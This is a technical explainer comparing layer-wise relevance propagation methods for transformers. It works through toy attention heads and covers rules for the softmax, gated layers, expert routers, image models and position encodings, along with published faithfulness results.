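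The 2019 LSTM paper found that signal-take-all can miss an input that acts through a gate. Arras and colleagues used a simple game in which an agent moves along a line and collects coins, which count only after it has picked up a moneybag. They trained an LSTM to predict the final reward from the sequence of moves and events. The network stored the moneybag in memory and used it to open the gate of its coin counter, so signal-take-all gave the moneybag no relevance, even though no coin would have counted without it. When they let relevance flow through the gate, the moneybag and the moves that led to it appeared in the explanation. A small amount of relevance then remained in the memory cell, so conservation was no longer exact.

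*RUDDER* (2018) uses such explanations to assign a delayed reward to the steps that caused it. It warns of the same risk, that a network may use its gates while the explanation gives them no relevance.

The loss also affects explanations of a model's internal parts. Achtibat and colleagues point out that CP-LRP cannot score anything in the query and key matrices. It can show that a head passed on useful information, but not which features made the head attend to the right token.

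### Whether the simplification is worth it

Stability is a strong reason to hold the weights constant. Achtibat and colleagues compared four ways of handling the softmax on a question about a Wikipedia article on Mount Everest. Two of them passed all the relevance of the attention weights back to the attention scores, and the resulting relevance values reached magnitudes of around 10¹⁵. With CP-LRP and AttnLRP, the values stayed between −4 and 4.

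In the toy head, the explosion happens because the second token has a score of 0 but a weight of 0.25. A rule that passes the weight's relevance to the score therefore causes the division by zero that normalization layers avoid. CP-LRP cannot cause this division because it never sends relevance to the scores. AttnLRP avoids it by letting a remainder absorb part of the relevance.

You et al. add two arguments against propagating relevance through the softmax at all. One is that the softmax produces equal, nonzero weights even when its inputs contain no evidence, and a propagation rule may treat these default weights as a contribution. This argument is weaker against AttnLRP, whose softmax rule multiplies by the attention score and so assigns no relevance to a score of exactly zero.

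Their other argument is that the linear approximation of the softmax can be far off when scores are large but similar. Suppose the toy head's scores were (10, 10), so that the weights were equal and the output was 3. Gradient × Input would assign −5 and 5 to the two scores. Setting the first score to zero would raise the output by about 1, and setting the second to zero would lower it by about 1, so the linear approximation has the signs right but makes the effects five times too large. A conservation check would not reveal the two errors because they cancel in the sum. CP-LRP assigns 0 to both scores, which is also wrong, but by less.

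You et al. found that CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out scores much better than AttnLRP on one of two text datasets and about equally well on the other. They tested only one full transformer, BERT. The two methods differ in how they split relevance between weights and values as well as in their softmax rule, so the softmax rule may not account for the whole difference in agreement.

Holding the attention weights constant also saves time, but few users would choose a method for such a small gain. The backward pass is faster because it can skip the softmax, the queries and the keys. On short movie reviews, Ali and colleagues measured 0.017 seconds per explanation for plain Gradient × Input, 0.014 with constant attention weights, and 0.012 with a constant normalization scale as well.

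Achtibat and colleagues, however, argue that ignoring queries and keys makes the scores less faithful, and AttnLRP did better than CP-LRP in their perturbation tests on language models. In one example, the model had to state how high an Everest expedition climbed in 1922, based on an article. AttnLRP put the most relevance on the correct number in the article, while CP-LRP put much of it on the token that marks the start of the text and highlighted several unrelated words. This is a single example from the team that developed AttnLRP, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

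For image models, the same team recommends CP-LRP's treatment of the softmax when computing time matters. The softmax adds noise to the gradients of deep vision transformers, and the softmax rule they suggest for these models takes longer to compute. They found that omitting this rule reduced faithfulness very little in standard vision transformers, provided that the linear layers used the γ-rule, which favors contributions with the same sign as the output.

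## Sending relevance through the softmax to queries and keys

CP-LRP stops at the attention weights, so a token receives no relevance for its effect on those weights. AttnLRP gives half of a head's relevance to the values and half to the weights, then passes the weights' half through the softmax to the attention scores and on to the queries and keys. Some of this relevance stays at the softmax instead of reaching the tokens, so the token scores no longer add up to the output.

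Some later methods do not send relevance through the softmax. *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes that DAVE, another 2026 method, holds the attention matrix fixed as CP-LRP does. *HiLRP* builds on AttnLRP but also uses CP-LRP's rule for attention.

### Weights times values

In the weighted sum O_jp = Σ_i A_ji V_ip, j is the token that the head updates, i is a token it attends to, and p is a coordinate of the value vectors. The ε-rule needs one fixed factor. One could apply it twice, treating first the values and then the attention weights as fixed. With ε = 0 this gives

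R(A_ji) = Σ_p (A_ji V_ip / O_jp) · R(O_jp)

R(V_ip) = Σ_j (A_ji V_ip / O_jp) · R(O_jp)

The attention weights' total relevance is the sum of the first line over i and j. For each output O_jp, the numerators add up to O_jp and cancel the denominator, which leaves Σ R(O_jp), the head's entire relevance. The values receive the same total, so the relevance doubles.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, had already shown that matrix multiplication breaks conservation. They restore it by rescaling the relevance of both factors so that the two totals sum to the relevance of the product. Since the factors of a matrix product start with equal totals, the correction halves both.

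Achtibat and colleagues arrive at the same halving through a rule for single products. Their uniform rule gives each factor of a product y = x_1 · x_2 · … · x_N the same share:

R(x_i) = R(y) / N

They derive it from Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a joint payoff among players. The players join one at a time in every possible order, and each player's Shapley value is the average amount by which its arrival raises the payoff. Here the players are the factors, and a factor that has not joined counts as zero. For 3 × 4, the first factor to join leaves the product at 0, and the second raises it to 12. Each factor comes second in half of the orders, so each gets 6. With N factors, only the last to join changes the product, and each factor is last in 1/N of the orders, so each gets 1/N of the product.

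A Taylor expansion at the actual input gives the same result. The linear terms for 3 × 4 are 12 and 12, so the remainder is −12. Splitting the remainder evenly leaves each factor with 6.

For attention, AttnLRP first applies the ε-rule to the sum, which gives each term A_ji V_ip its share, and then halves that share between the two factors. Together the two steps put a 2 in the denominator:

R(A_ji) = Σ_p [ A_ji V_ip / (2 · O_jp + ε) ] · R(O_jp)

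The formula for V_ip is the same, except that it sums over j. In the toy head, with weights (0.75, 0.25), values (2, 4) and an output of 2.5, the products of weight and value are 1.5 and 1.0. Each product is split equally between its weight and its value, so the two weights receive relevances of 0.75 and 0.5, as do the two values.

Zero is a questionable baseline for an attention weight, because a query's weights sum to 1 and no set of attention scores can remove one weight and leave the others unchanged. Equal attention, (0.5, 0.5), is arguably a more natural baseline for the toy head. With that baseline for the weights and zero still the baseline for the values, Shapley values assign 0.25 and −0.5 to the weights and 1.25 and 1.5 to the values. These four relevances also sum to 2.5, but the weights' share is now negative, because the head's preference for the first token lowered the output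 from 3 under equal attention to 2.5. The uniform rule gives both weights positive relevance, and only the softmax rule accounts for the preference lowering the output.

### The softmax rule

Let x_1, …, x_N be the attention scores of one query and s_1, …, s_N its attention weights. Raising one score raises its own weight and lowers all the others:

∂s_j/∂x_i = s_j (δ_ij − s_i)

AttnLRP replaces the softmax with its Taylor expansion at the actual scores,

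s_j = Σ_i s_j (δ_ij − s_i) x_i + b_j

where b_j is the remainder. Each score then receives a part of R(s_j) equal to its linear term divided by s_j. The factor s_j cancels, which leaves (δ_ij − s_i) x_i · R(s_j). Summing over all the weights gives the softmax rule:

R(x_i) = x_i · (R(s_i) − s_i · Σ_j R(s_j))

The bracket compares the relevance of a weight with what it would have if relevance were proportional to attention. In the toy head, the weights have a total relevance of 1.25. The first token has 75% of the attention but only 60% of this relevance, so its bracket is negative. The second token has 25% of the attention and 40% of the relevance, so its bracket is positive. The scores receive

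R(x_1) = ln 3 × (0.75 − 0.75 × 1.25) = −0.21

R(x_2) = 0 × (0.5 − 0.25 × 1.25) = 0

The first score has negative relevance because it directs attention to a token whose value, 2, lies below the output of 2.5. Setting this score to zero would equalize the weights and raise the output to 3, so the negative sign is correct.

Arras and colleagues prove that the rule is the same as Gradient × Input on the softmax. So within an attention head, AttnLRP differs from plain Gradient × Input only in halving the relevance at each product. Plain Gradient × Input gave the first score −0.41, twice the value AttnLRP gives it.

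### How much relevance the remainder absorbs

The weights had a relevance of 1.25, but the scores receive only −0.21. The remainder, b_j = s_j (1 − x_j + Σ_i s_i x_i), accounts for the difference. This formula splits the toy head's weights as follows.

| Token | Weight | Linear part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.75 | 0.206 | 0.544 |
| Second | 0.25 | −0.206 | 0.456 |

The remainder takes 0.544/0.75 of the first weight's relevance, which is 0.544, and 0.456/0.25 of the second's, which is 0.912. The second amount is more than that weight's entire relevance. About 1.46 of the head's 2.5 units of relevance therefore goes to no token.

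Achtibat and colleagues defend this by comparing the remainder to a bias. If all the scores are zero, the softmax still gives every token a weight of 1/N, and no score is responsible for that weight. They accept strict conservation for RMSNorm and matrix multiplication, which, unlike the softmax, output zero when their inputs are zero.

The remainder is only partly like a learned bias, because it changes with the scores, while a learned bias is the same for every input. If one token out of 1,000 gets nearly all the attention, the linear part of its weight is close to zero and the remainder is close to 1. The default weight of 1/N accounts for only 0.001 of that remainder. The rest is the error of the linear approximation, which includes the effect of the scores that caused the head to attend to this token.

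One can express the loss with the covariance that appeared in Gradient × Input's conservation error. For a single output coordinate O_j, the remainder absorbs the fraction

½ · (1 − Cov_j(Z_j, V) / O_j)

of its relevance. In the toy head the covariance is −0.41, so the fraction is 58%. If the scores are all equal, or if one token gets all the attention, the covariance is zero and the head loses exactly half.

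This loss can distort the comparison between attention and residual connections. Suppose a head attends to a single token and adds 10 to the 10 carried by the residual connection. The sum has a relevance of 20, and each path receives 10. AttnLRP passes on all 10 through the residual connection but only 5 through the head, by way of the value. CP-LRP would pass on 10 through each. Under AttnLRP, information that passes through three such heads in a row keeps an eighth of its relevance. In a model that predicts the next word from the last token's vector, earlier tokens can influence the prediction only through attention, so AttnLRP may underrate them relative to the last token.

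The papers agree on the mathematics of this loss but differ on whether the remainder counts as a recipient of relevance. Arras and colleagues write that the softmax rule does not conserve relevance between the layer's outputs and inputs, though they consider it justified by the comparison with a bias. You and colleagues write that AttnLRP's rules conserve relevance locally. Achtibat and colleagues regard the absorbed relevance as preserved because they count the bias as an additional neuron.

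The description by Arras and colleagues is more useful for reading token scores. If the logit is 8, a token with an AttnLRP score of 2 does not account for a quarter of it. The scores would not add up to the logit even if the model's biases were set to zero, because the softmax still leaves a remainder. The ranking of tokens by score can still be informative, and perturbation tests use only that ranking.

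### From scores to queries and keys

An attention score is again a sum of products, Z_ji = Σ_r Q_jr K_ir / √d_k, where r runs over the coordinates of the query and key. AttnLRP handles it like the weighted sum of values. Writing c_jir for the term Q_jr K_ir / √d_k, the query receives

R(Q_jr) = Σ_i [ c_jir / (2 · Z_ji + ε · sign(Z_ji)) ] · R(Z_ji)

The key K_ir receives the same expression, summed over j. The ε-rule then propagates the relevance of the queries, keys and values through their learned matrices to the token vectors.

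In the toy head, the query and the first key each get −0.10, and the second key gets 0. Adding each token's value and key relevance gives 0.65 for the first token and 0.50 for the second, compared with 1.5 and 1.0 under CP-LRP. AttnLRP reduces the first token's lead but leaves its score positive, even though deleting that token would raise the output from 2.5 to 4.

In the head where the word "first" selects the number 10 over the number 2, CP-LRP gave "first" no relevance, while the extra steps in AttnLRP give it 0.40. The two attention scores, ln 3 and −ln 3, each receive 0.40, because a high score for the larger number and a low score for the smaller one both raise the output. The query gets half of each, which adds up to the 0.40 for "first". The tokens 10 and 2 get 4.70 and 0.30, and the remainder absorbs 3.81 of the 9.2.

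The word's score now has the right sign, but it is small. The word receives about 7% of the relevance that reaches the tokens, whereas its leave-one-out score is a third of the total. Its share is small because the query's relevance has been halved twice and passed through a linear approximation.

Even so, this limited credit improved the results in tests by Achtibat and colleagues. When they replaced only CP-LRP's attention rules on LLaMA 2-7b, their perturbation score (higher is better) rose from 1.72 to 2.09 on movie reviews and from 7.85 to 9.49 on Wikipedia text.

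### Scores have no natural zero

The softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 5 to both scores in the toy head leaves the weights, the output and the bracketed terms in the softmax rule unchanged. But the rule multiplies each bracketed term by the score, so the relevance of the scores changes.

| Attention scores | R(x₁) | R(x₂) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.10, 0) | −0.21 | 0 | −0.21 |
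| (6.10, 5) | −1.14 | 0.94 | −0.21 |
| (−3.90, −5) | 0.73 | −0.94 | −0.21 |

The sum stays the same because the brackets add up to zero, so the remainder also absorbs the same amount, but the individual values can take almost any size and either sign. Gradient × Input measures each score's contribution relative to a score of zero, and zero has no special meaning in the softmax. R(x_i) therefore doesn't show whether attending to token i helped or hurt the output. The bracket alone is a better indicator because a shift does not affect it.

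The source of the shift determines whether it affects the token scores. Some models add a learned bias to every key. The bias has the same dot product with the query for every key, so it shifts all of that query's attention scores equally and leaves the attention weights unchanged. AttnLRP's token scores don't change either. The bias absorbs each key's additional relevance, and the additional amounts in the query cancel because the brackets sum to zero.

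The problem is harder to avoid when the shift comes from the token vectors. If all of them share a component that adds 5 to every score, the keys receive −0.57 and 0.47 instead of −0.10 and 0, and this relevance passes to the tokens. The shared component does not change the attention weights, yet it makes the first token look harmful and the second look helpful. The total over both tokens is still correct, so a conservation check would not detect the error. AttnLRP also violates implementation invariance in a separate way, because its relevance scores depend on the order in which a network multiplies three or more factors.

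### Earlier rules and why they explode

LRP was applied to attention mechanisms before transformers. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation*, used it on a recurrent Chinese–English translation model with attention. In one example, the model left out a word. Its attention was focused on the correct source word, but relevance was higher for the end-of-sentence marker, which was consistent with the model ending its translation too early.

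Ding and colleagues ignore nonlinear functions when they propagate relevance. For the softmax, this gives the identity rule, under which each score receives the full relevance of its own weight. For products, they divide relevance in proportion to the values of the factors. This conserves the total but can badly distort the factors' shares when they have opposite signs and nearly cancel. With factors of 0.75 and −0.70, the denominator is their sum, 0.05, and the factors receive 15 and −14 times the relevance of their product.

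In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) brought these rules to transformers. They wanted to rank attention heads, so they propagated relevance back to the heads but not to the input tokens. Chefer and colleagues also use the identity rule at the softmax, in a method that combines relevance with gradients and attention maps.

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, replaced the identity rule with a Taylor expansion. They wanted to know how much a translation model relies on the source sentence and how much on the words it has already produced, so they needed shares that add up to a fixed total. To get them, they divided the part of the expansion that belongs to no input equally among all the inputs. They found that the source loses influence as the translation gets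 longer, and that models trained on more data rely on the source more.

The next table shows the main options applied to the toy head. The first two rows and the last start from the relevance that AttnLRP assigns to the weights, 0.75 and 0.5. The even-spread row divides the entire remainder equally, as Achtibat and colleagues do in their comparison.

| Treatment of the softmax | Used by | First score (ln 3) | Second score (0) | Absorbed |
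|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity rule | Ding and colleagues, Chefer and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Remainder spread evenly | Voita and colleagues, in a related form | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Constant weights | CP-LRP | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remainder kept separate | AttnLRP | −0.21 | 0 | 1.46 |

The identity rule and the even spread both conserve relevance, but they give the first score positive relevance even though it lowers the output. They are also unstable because they assign relevance to the second score, which is zero.

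The instability doesn't appear in the toy head because its query and keys are single numbers. Suppose instead that they are vectors, and that the second score is zero because its two terms, 2 and −2, cancel. The identity rule gives this score a relevance of 0.5. The next step has to split the 0.5 in proportion to the two terms, which means dividing by their sum, zero. If a stabilizing ε of 10⁻⁶ is added to this denominator, the two entries of the key receive relevances of one million and minus one million, and so do the entries of the query.

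At first these relevance values cancel within each vector. In lower layers, different entries draw on different mixtures of tokens, so the values stop canceling, and every near-zero score there can magnify them again. AttnLRP avoids this because a score's relevance is proportional to the score, and the next step divides by the score, which removes that factor. As the second score approaches zero, the relevance values of its key's two entries approach 0.19 and −0.19.

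Achtibat and colleagues saw numerical instabilities of this kind in LLaMA 2-7b with two variants, the identity rule and the even spread, in their comparison on the Everest article. Both variants differed from AttnLRP only in how they handled the softmax.

This comparison tests a softmax rule with the ε-rule, but the original method of Voita and colleagues used a different rule for linear layers. That rule counts only positive contributions, so each input gets a share between 0 and 1. In principle this prevents the shares from exploding, but it also means they cannot show that a token lowered the output. Achtibat and colleagues still reported numerical instabilities in preliminary experiments with the methods of Voita and Chefer, and left both methods out of their main comparison.

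### Confident attention and temperature

AttnLRP shares the weakness of Gradient × Input when one token gets nearly all the attention. The softmax is then saturated, meaning its derivative is close to zero. If s_i = 1 and only that weight has relevance, the softmax rule gives x_i · (R(s_i) − R(s_i)) = 0, so the queries and keys receive no relevance.

With the word "first", for example, a larger query makes the head more certain to pick the number 10, so the word matters more, but its score falls.

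| Query | Attention weights | AttnLRP score of "first" | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln 3 ≈ 1.1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.40 | 3.20 |
| 3 | 0.998 and 0.002 | 0.03 | 3.98 |
| 10 | nearly 1 and 0 | nearly 0 | 4.00 |

AttnLRP therefore assigns the least relevance to queries and keys when attention is most concentrated. For a head that consistently attends to a single token, AttnLRP ranks the tokens much as CP-LRP does but gives the values only half as much relevance. Achtibat and colleagues point out that relevance can still flow through the values in this case, so saturation does not completely block relevance through the head.

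A standalone softmax, such as the final one in a classifier that turns logits into probabilities, has no such second path. With logits of 10 and 0, the first class has a probability of 0.99995. If propagation starts from this probability instead of the logit, the softmax rule passes on only 0.0005, and the remainder absorbs the rest.

For this case, Achtibat and colleagues suggest dividing the logits by a temperature T above 1 before the softmax. With T = 10, the logits become 1 and 0, the probability falls to 0.73, and the rule passes on 0.20. The scores then explain this lower probability, not the one the model actually output. The team left the effect of temperature for future work. In their own LRP experiments, they avoided the problem by removing the final softmax and explaining the logits.

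## Rules for the remaining parts of the network

A full explanation also needs rules for residual connections, feed-forward layers, position encodings and, in some language models, gates or expert routers. Image transformers need a less noisy rule for their linear layers. One can choose these rules independently of the rule for attention. For example, *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) holds the attention weights constant, as CP-LRP does, but splits relevance equally at gates, as AttnLRP does.

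### Residual connections

At a residual connection, the ε-rule applies with both weights equal to 1. If u is the vector that entered the sublayer and v is the sublayer's output, each entry of the sum u + v divides its relevance R in proportion to the two terms:

R(u) = u/(u + v) · R,  R(v) = v/(u + v) · R

LXT, the AttnLRP team's software library, uses this rule. If u is 3 and v is 1, three quarters of the relevance continues down the residual connection and one quarter enters the sublayer.

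The scores become very large when the two terms nearly cancel. Chefer and colleagues give the example u = e^a and v = 1 − e^a, where a is large. The sum is 1, and if its relevance is also 1, the terms receive e^a and 1 − e^a. With a = 10, these are about 22,026 and −22,025. They still add up to 1, so a conservation check would not flag them.

To prevent such scores, Chefer and colleagues rescale the total relevance of each branch to lie between zero and the relevance of the sum. With u = 100 and v = −99, the scores of 100 and −99 become 0.503 and 0.497. The new scores are easier to display, but v now has positive relevance even though it lowered the sum by 99. Splitting relevance by absolute size caused the same error in the two-input neuron.

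The large scores can be correct. Setting u to zero would lower the sum from 1 to −99, so 100 is the correct leave-one-out score for this step. CP-LRP and AttnLRP keep such scores. In both methods, an entry's relevance is its value multiplied by a coefficient, so the relevance of u + v shrinks along with the sum and the division by u + v cancels. A small sum therefore cannot make relevance explode the way the identity rule does at the softmax. Large scores of opposite sign at a residual connection mean that the sublayer removed much of what the connection carried.

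Work on ResNets, image networks with residual connections, has tried other ways to divide the relevance. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) works with relative scores and found artifacts when the two branches differed in magnitude, so it normalizes the branches' scores before adding them. CP-LRP and AttnLRP do not need this step because the scores of both branches are already in the units of the logit. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (2024) considers several splits and criticizes the simplest for ignoring how much each element contributes. The ε-rule takes that contribution into account.

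### Activation functions

In a standard feed-forward layer, the ε-rule applies to the two linear maps, and the identity rule applies to the activation function between them. Achtibat and colleagues use the identity rule for every function with one input and one output.

Many current models use smooth relatives of max(0, z), such as GELU and SiLU. SiLU is z · σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) lies between 0 and 1. Gradient × Input does not conserve relevance here. It multiplies the relevance by

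z · SiLU′(z) / SiLU(z) = 1 + z (1 − σ(z))

This factor is 1.24 at z = 2 and −0.76 at z = −2, so a sufficiently negative input reverses the sign of the relevance. For max(0, z), the factor is 1 whenever the neuron is active, so no correction is needed. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues implement the identity rule by holding σ(z) constant, which makes SiLU linear in z. The same method works for GELU.

The identity rule is well justified for these functions. Because SiLU(0) = 0, setting z to zero removes the whole output, so the leave-one-out score of z equals the output. The rule would be risky for a plain sigmoid because σ(0) = 0.5, so an input of zero would receive relevance and the next step would have to divide by zero.

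Older code may lack a rule for the activation functions of the feed-forward layers. Arras and colleagues point out that early implementations of LRP for transformers, including that of Ali and colleagues, used LRP rules only in the attention part.

### Gated feed-forward layers

The Llama models and Mixtral use a feed-forward layer with an extra matrix. It computes

SiLU(W₁x) ⊙ W₂x

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and then applies a final linear map. The SiLU factor acts as a gate on the other factor, the signal. Both depend on the input, so Gradient × Input counts the product twice, as it does in attention.

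Suppose the gate's input is 2 and the signal is 5. The gate is SiLU(2) = 1.76, and the product is 8.8.

| Rule | Gate's input | Signal | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 10.9 | 8.8 | 19.7 |
| Constant gate | 0 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Uniform rule | 4.4 | 4.4 | 8.8 |
| Leave-one-out | 8.8 | 8.8 | 17.6 |

In gated layers, AttnLRP applies the uniform rule to the product and the identity rule to SiLU. Treating the gate as a constant is the natural extension of CP-LRP, but Ali and colleagues did not discuss gated layers. Achtibat and colleagues added this rule to compare CP-LRP with AttnLRP on models with such layers. Their CP-LRP results on LLaMA 2 and Mixtral therefore depend partly on their own extension.

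The equal split is better justified for SiLU gates than for attention or LSTMs, because a SiLU gate is zero when its input is zero, as the derivation from Shapley values assumes. Its poor results in LSTMs are therefore only weak evidence against using it here. Treating the gate as constant gives no relevance to a feature that matters only because it opens the gate. Achtibat and colleagues found that the equal split gave more faithful scores than a constant gate in both models.

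A feed-forward layer processes each token separately, so the gate and the signal come from the same token vector. Apart from the effect of biases, both rules assign that token the same total relevance and differ only in how they distribute it across the vector's entries. The choice of rule can still change the final token scores, because earlier attention layers may have filled those entries from different tokens.

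Rezaei Jafari and colleagues implement the equal split by detaching half of the product, which halves the gradient without changing the model's output.

### Expert routers

A mixture-of-experts model has several feed-forward networks, or experts, in place of one, and uses only a few of them for each token. As *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes, a router computes a score for every expert, selects a subset and gives the selected experts positive weights. The other experts have a weight of zero. In Mixtral 8x7b, the layer computes

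y = Σ_i softmax(TopK(W_g x))_i · FFN_i(x)

where W_g is the router's matrix, TopK keeps the highest scores and FFN_i is expert i.

A mixture-of-experts layer has the same form as an attention head, with the experts' outputs as the values, so the same rules apply. Achtibat and colleagues again extend CP-LRP, here by treating the router weights as constants, which leaves all the relevance with the experts' outputs. AttnLRP instead gives half of the relevance to the router weights. This half passes through the softmax rule to the scores, then through W_g to the token vector.

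The softmax remainder absorbs relevance in the router too, so AttnLRP may underrate expert layers relative to the residual connection. But in tests on Mixtral, Achtibat and colleagues found that AttnLRP identified the answer in a text better with its own router rule than with router weights treated as constants.

Router scores have no natural zero either, but this matters less than in attention. The router computes all its scores from the same token vector, so if its matrix adds the same amount to every score, the extra relevance cancels when it is propagated back to that vector.

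Neither rule explains why the router selected particular experts. A feature may have determined which of two experts was chosen, but it receives no relevance for that because the rejected expert is absent from the sum. If a model selects a single expert and then applies the softmax, that expert's weight is always 1, and the softmax rule assigns no relevance to the router.

Other models apply the softmax to all experts before selecting some of them. The scores of rejected experts then affect the weights of the selected ones, so the softmax rule can assign relevance to those scores. Anyone reusing code written for Mixtral should therefore check the order of these two steps.

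### Image transformers and the γ-rule

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and turns them into tokens with a convolution, here a linear map applied to each patch. When every linear layer uses the ε-rule, the model's relevance maps are noisy. Achtibat and colleagues attribute this to gradient shattering, the tendency of gradients in deep networks to become erratic. The ε-rule is susceptible to this because it is equivalent to Gradient × Input on linear layers. The team saw no noise in language models and suggests that this may be because text is discrete.

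The γ-rule reduces the noise by giving extra weight to contributions that have the same sign as the neuron's output. Let c_ij = x_i w_ij be the contribution of input i to output z_j, and let c⁺ = max(0, c). For a positive output,

R_i = Σ_j [ (c_ij + γ c_ij⁺) / (z_j + γ Σ_k c_kj⁺) ] · R_j

For a negative output, c⁻ = min(0, c) replaces c⁺. With γ = 0, the rule is the ε-rule with ε = 0. As γ grows, the opposing contributions have less influence. The following table shows the effect of γ on two neurons whose relevance equals their output.

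| γ | Contributions 6 and −2 | Contributions 100 and −99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6, −2 | 100, −99 |
| 0.05 | 5.86, −1.86 | 17.5, −16.5 |
| 0.25 | 5.45, −1.45 | 4.8, −3.8 |
| ∞ | 4, 0 | 1, 0 |

A small γ barely changes the scores for the neuron whose contributions mostly have the same sign, but greatly reduces the scores for the neuron whose contributions nearly cancel. This is why it removes noise. However, the scores no longer match each input's contribution. Removing the input that contributed 100 would still lower the second neuron's output by 100, but the rule with γ = 0.25 gives that input a score of only 4.8.

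For vision transformers, Achtibat and colleagues recommend the following settings, which gave the most faithful scores in their perturbation tests:

| Layer | Rule |
|---|---|
| Convolution | γ-rule, γ = 0.25 |
| Linear layers outside attention | γ-rule, γ = 0.05 |
| Maps to queries, keys and values | ε-rule |
| Map that joins the attention heads | ε-rule |

The same settings worked best for AttnLRP and CP-LRP, and a search on two larger vision transformers found the same ones. The team warns that other models may need different values. The γ-rule made both methods substantially more faithful on image models, so tuning it is worth the effort.

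LXT's *Quickstart* suggests a simple way to tune γ. It combines three values for convolutions (0.1, 0.25 and 100) with five for linear layers (0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 1) and lets the user inspect the 15 resulting maps. But a clean map may not be faithful, and large values of γ suppress negative evidence. It is better to choose γ using a perturbation test on a separate set of images.

Achtibat and colleagues also propose a softmax rule for image models that keeps only positive terms. With the linear terms t_ji = x_i · ∂s_j/∂x_i and the remainder b_j, it is

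R(x_i) = Σ_j [ t_ji⁺ / (Σ_k t_jk⁺ + b_j⁺) ] · R(s_j)

In the toy head, the positive-only rule gives the first attention score a relevance of +0.21, while the ordinary softmax rule gives −0.21. Raising that score increases the first attention weight and decreases the second, but the positive-only rule omits the decrease, so it assigns positive relevance to a score that lowered the output. Holding the attention weights constant avoids this error.

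### Position encodings

Attention by itself does not encode the order of the tokens, so most transformers add information about position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, argue that earlier LRP methods lose the relevance that belongs to this information. Their method, PA-LRP, treats each input as a token paired with its position and assigns relevance to both. It uses the rules of AttnLRP for everything else.

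With learned encodings, the model stores a vector P_i for each position and adds it to the token's vector E_i. The first block receives z_i = E_i + P_i, and the ε-rule divides the relevance entry by entry:

R(E_i) = E_i/(E_i + P_i) · R(z_i),  R(P_i) = P_i/(E_i + P_i) · R(z_i)

Sinusoidal encodings, which use fixed sine and cosine values for P_i, work the same way. Counting only R(E_i) breaks conservation because the position's share is missing. Bakish and colleagues measured this share in the vision transformer DeiT. It was 16.75% of the relevance in the Tiny version, 22.39% in Small and 9.22% in Base.

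R(E_i) and R(P_i) add up to R(z_i), so one can recover the position's share without a new method by computing relevance after the model has added the position vector. LXT's examples for BERT and GPT-2 compute relevance at the token vectors, before this addition, so they leave that share out.

Rotary encodings, which the Llama models use, have no position vector to add. In every layer, the model rotates the coordinates of each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position. The dot product of a query and a key then depends on the distance between their tokens. AttnLRP treats the rotation as a fixed linear map, so the query and key receive all the relevance. PA-LRP treats it as a factor of its own and gives it half:

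R(rotation_i) = ½ R(Q̃_i) + ½ R(K̃_i)

Here Q̃_i and K̃_i are the rotated query and key of token i. Each layer stores its positional relevance separately, in what Bakish and colleagues call a sink, and the method adds the relevance from all the sinks to the token's score at the end.

The conservation argument assumes that the original method already conserves relevance. If every layer then moves part of the relevance into its sink and passes on the rest, the relevance of the tokens and sinks still adds up to the full output. This holds as long as the half assigned to the rotation is subtracted from the relevance of the queries and keys. But AttnLRP does not satisfy the initial assumption, because its softmax remainder absorbs relevance that reaches neither the tokens nor the sinks.

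The equal split is also hard to justify for a rotation. At position 0, the rotation leaves the query and key unchanged, yet it still receives half of their relevance. A token's positional relevance in a layer is half the relevance of its rotated query and key, whatever the angle. It does not measure how the output would change if the token were at another position. In practice, PA-LRP differs from AttnLRP mainly by crediting this relevance directly to the token at that position. AttnLRP sends it to lower layers, where attention can pass it on to other tokens.

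Bakish and colleagues support their case with a small model that uses ALiBi, an encoding that adjusts each attention score according to the distance between the tokens. In this model the queries and keys are zero and both values equal a constant b. Standard LRP gives every token a score of zero, which they consider unfaithful because the output depends on position. But their calculation omits the softmax. With the softmax, each query's attention weights would sum to 1, so the output would be b at every position and zero would be the right score.

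Their rule for ALiBi has a further problem. It divides the relevance of the distance i − j between the two positions in proportion to i and −j. For neighboring tokens at positions 100 and 99, this gives 100 and −99 times the relevance of the distance, the same cancellation as in a residual sum. (The published formula omits the minus sign, so its two shares do not add up to the relevance of the distance.)

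### Results of PA-LRP

PA-LRP makes a second change, unrelated to position. When it adds up the entries of a token's relevance vectors, it keeps only the positive ones. If one entry of E_i has a relevance of 3 and the matching entry of P_i has −1, the method counts 3 instead of 2. The final scores are therefore never negative and no longer add up to the output, even if all earlier steps conserved relevance.

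Bakish and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA 3 8B with multiple-choice questions and next-word prediction. The table gives the results for adding tokens in order of relevance. "Activation" is the area under the curve of the model's response, and "error" measures the deviation from the model's original output. The position-only variant uses only the relevance in the sinks.

| Task and measure | AttnLRP | Position only | PA-LRP |
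|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, activation (higher is better) | 0.365 | 0.374 | 0.377 |
| Questions, error (lower is better) | 66.4 | 61.0 | 61.3 |
| Next word, activation (higher is better) | 0.559 | 0.557 | 0.562 |
| Next word, error (lower is better) | 41.7 | 40.5 | 40.5 |

The improvement over AttnLRP is about 3% in activation and 8% in error on the questions, and smaller on next-word prediction. Removing tokens gave similar differences. On a smaller model, Tiny-LLaMA, the full method reduced the error by 39% and the position-only variant reduced it by 51%. Bakish and colleagues report the 51% figure as the result for their approach.

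On DeiT, they masked image patches and recorded the model's accuracy for its original prediction. They also compared the maps with human-drawn outlines of the objects. Each cell shows AttnLRP first and PA-LRP second.

| Test | Base | Small | Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least relevant masked first (higher is better) | 52.2 → 55.0 | 50.7 → 53.5 | 43.8 → 50.1 |
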